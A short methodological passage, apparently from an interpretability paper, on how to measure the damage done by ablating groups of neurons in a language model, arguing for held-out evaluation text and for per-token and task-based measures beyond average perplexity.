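The text used to measure the damage must be different from the text used to choose the neurons. Otherwise, the least active group could look harmless only because its neurons had low activity on that text. The means and optimised constants must also come from separate text, because constants fitted to the test text would make removal look less harmful than it is. Ideally, the test would include both new samples from the same source and other kinds of text, such as code.

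Finally, average perplexity should not be the only result. If removing a group of neurons raises the loss by 1 nat on half of the tokens and lowers it by 1 nat on the other half, perplexity stays the same even though the prediction for every token has changed. Comparing the full predictions with those of the intact model, as Li and Janson do, would detect this. Separate figures for rare tokens, grammatical words and the most severely affected tokens would show how the damage is distributed. Tests of knowledge, grammar and reasoning are also necessary, including some in which the model chooses between answers and some in which it writes its own.
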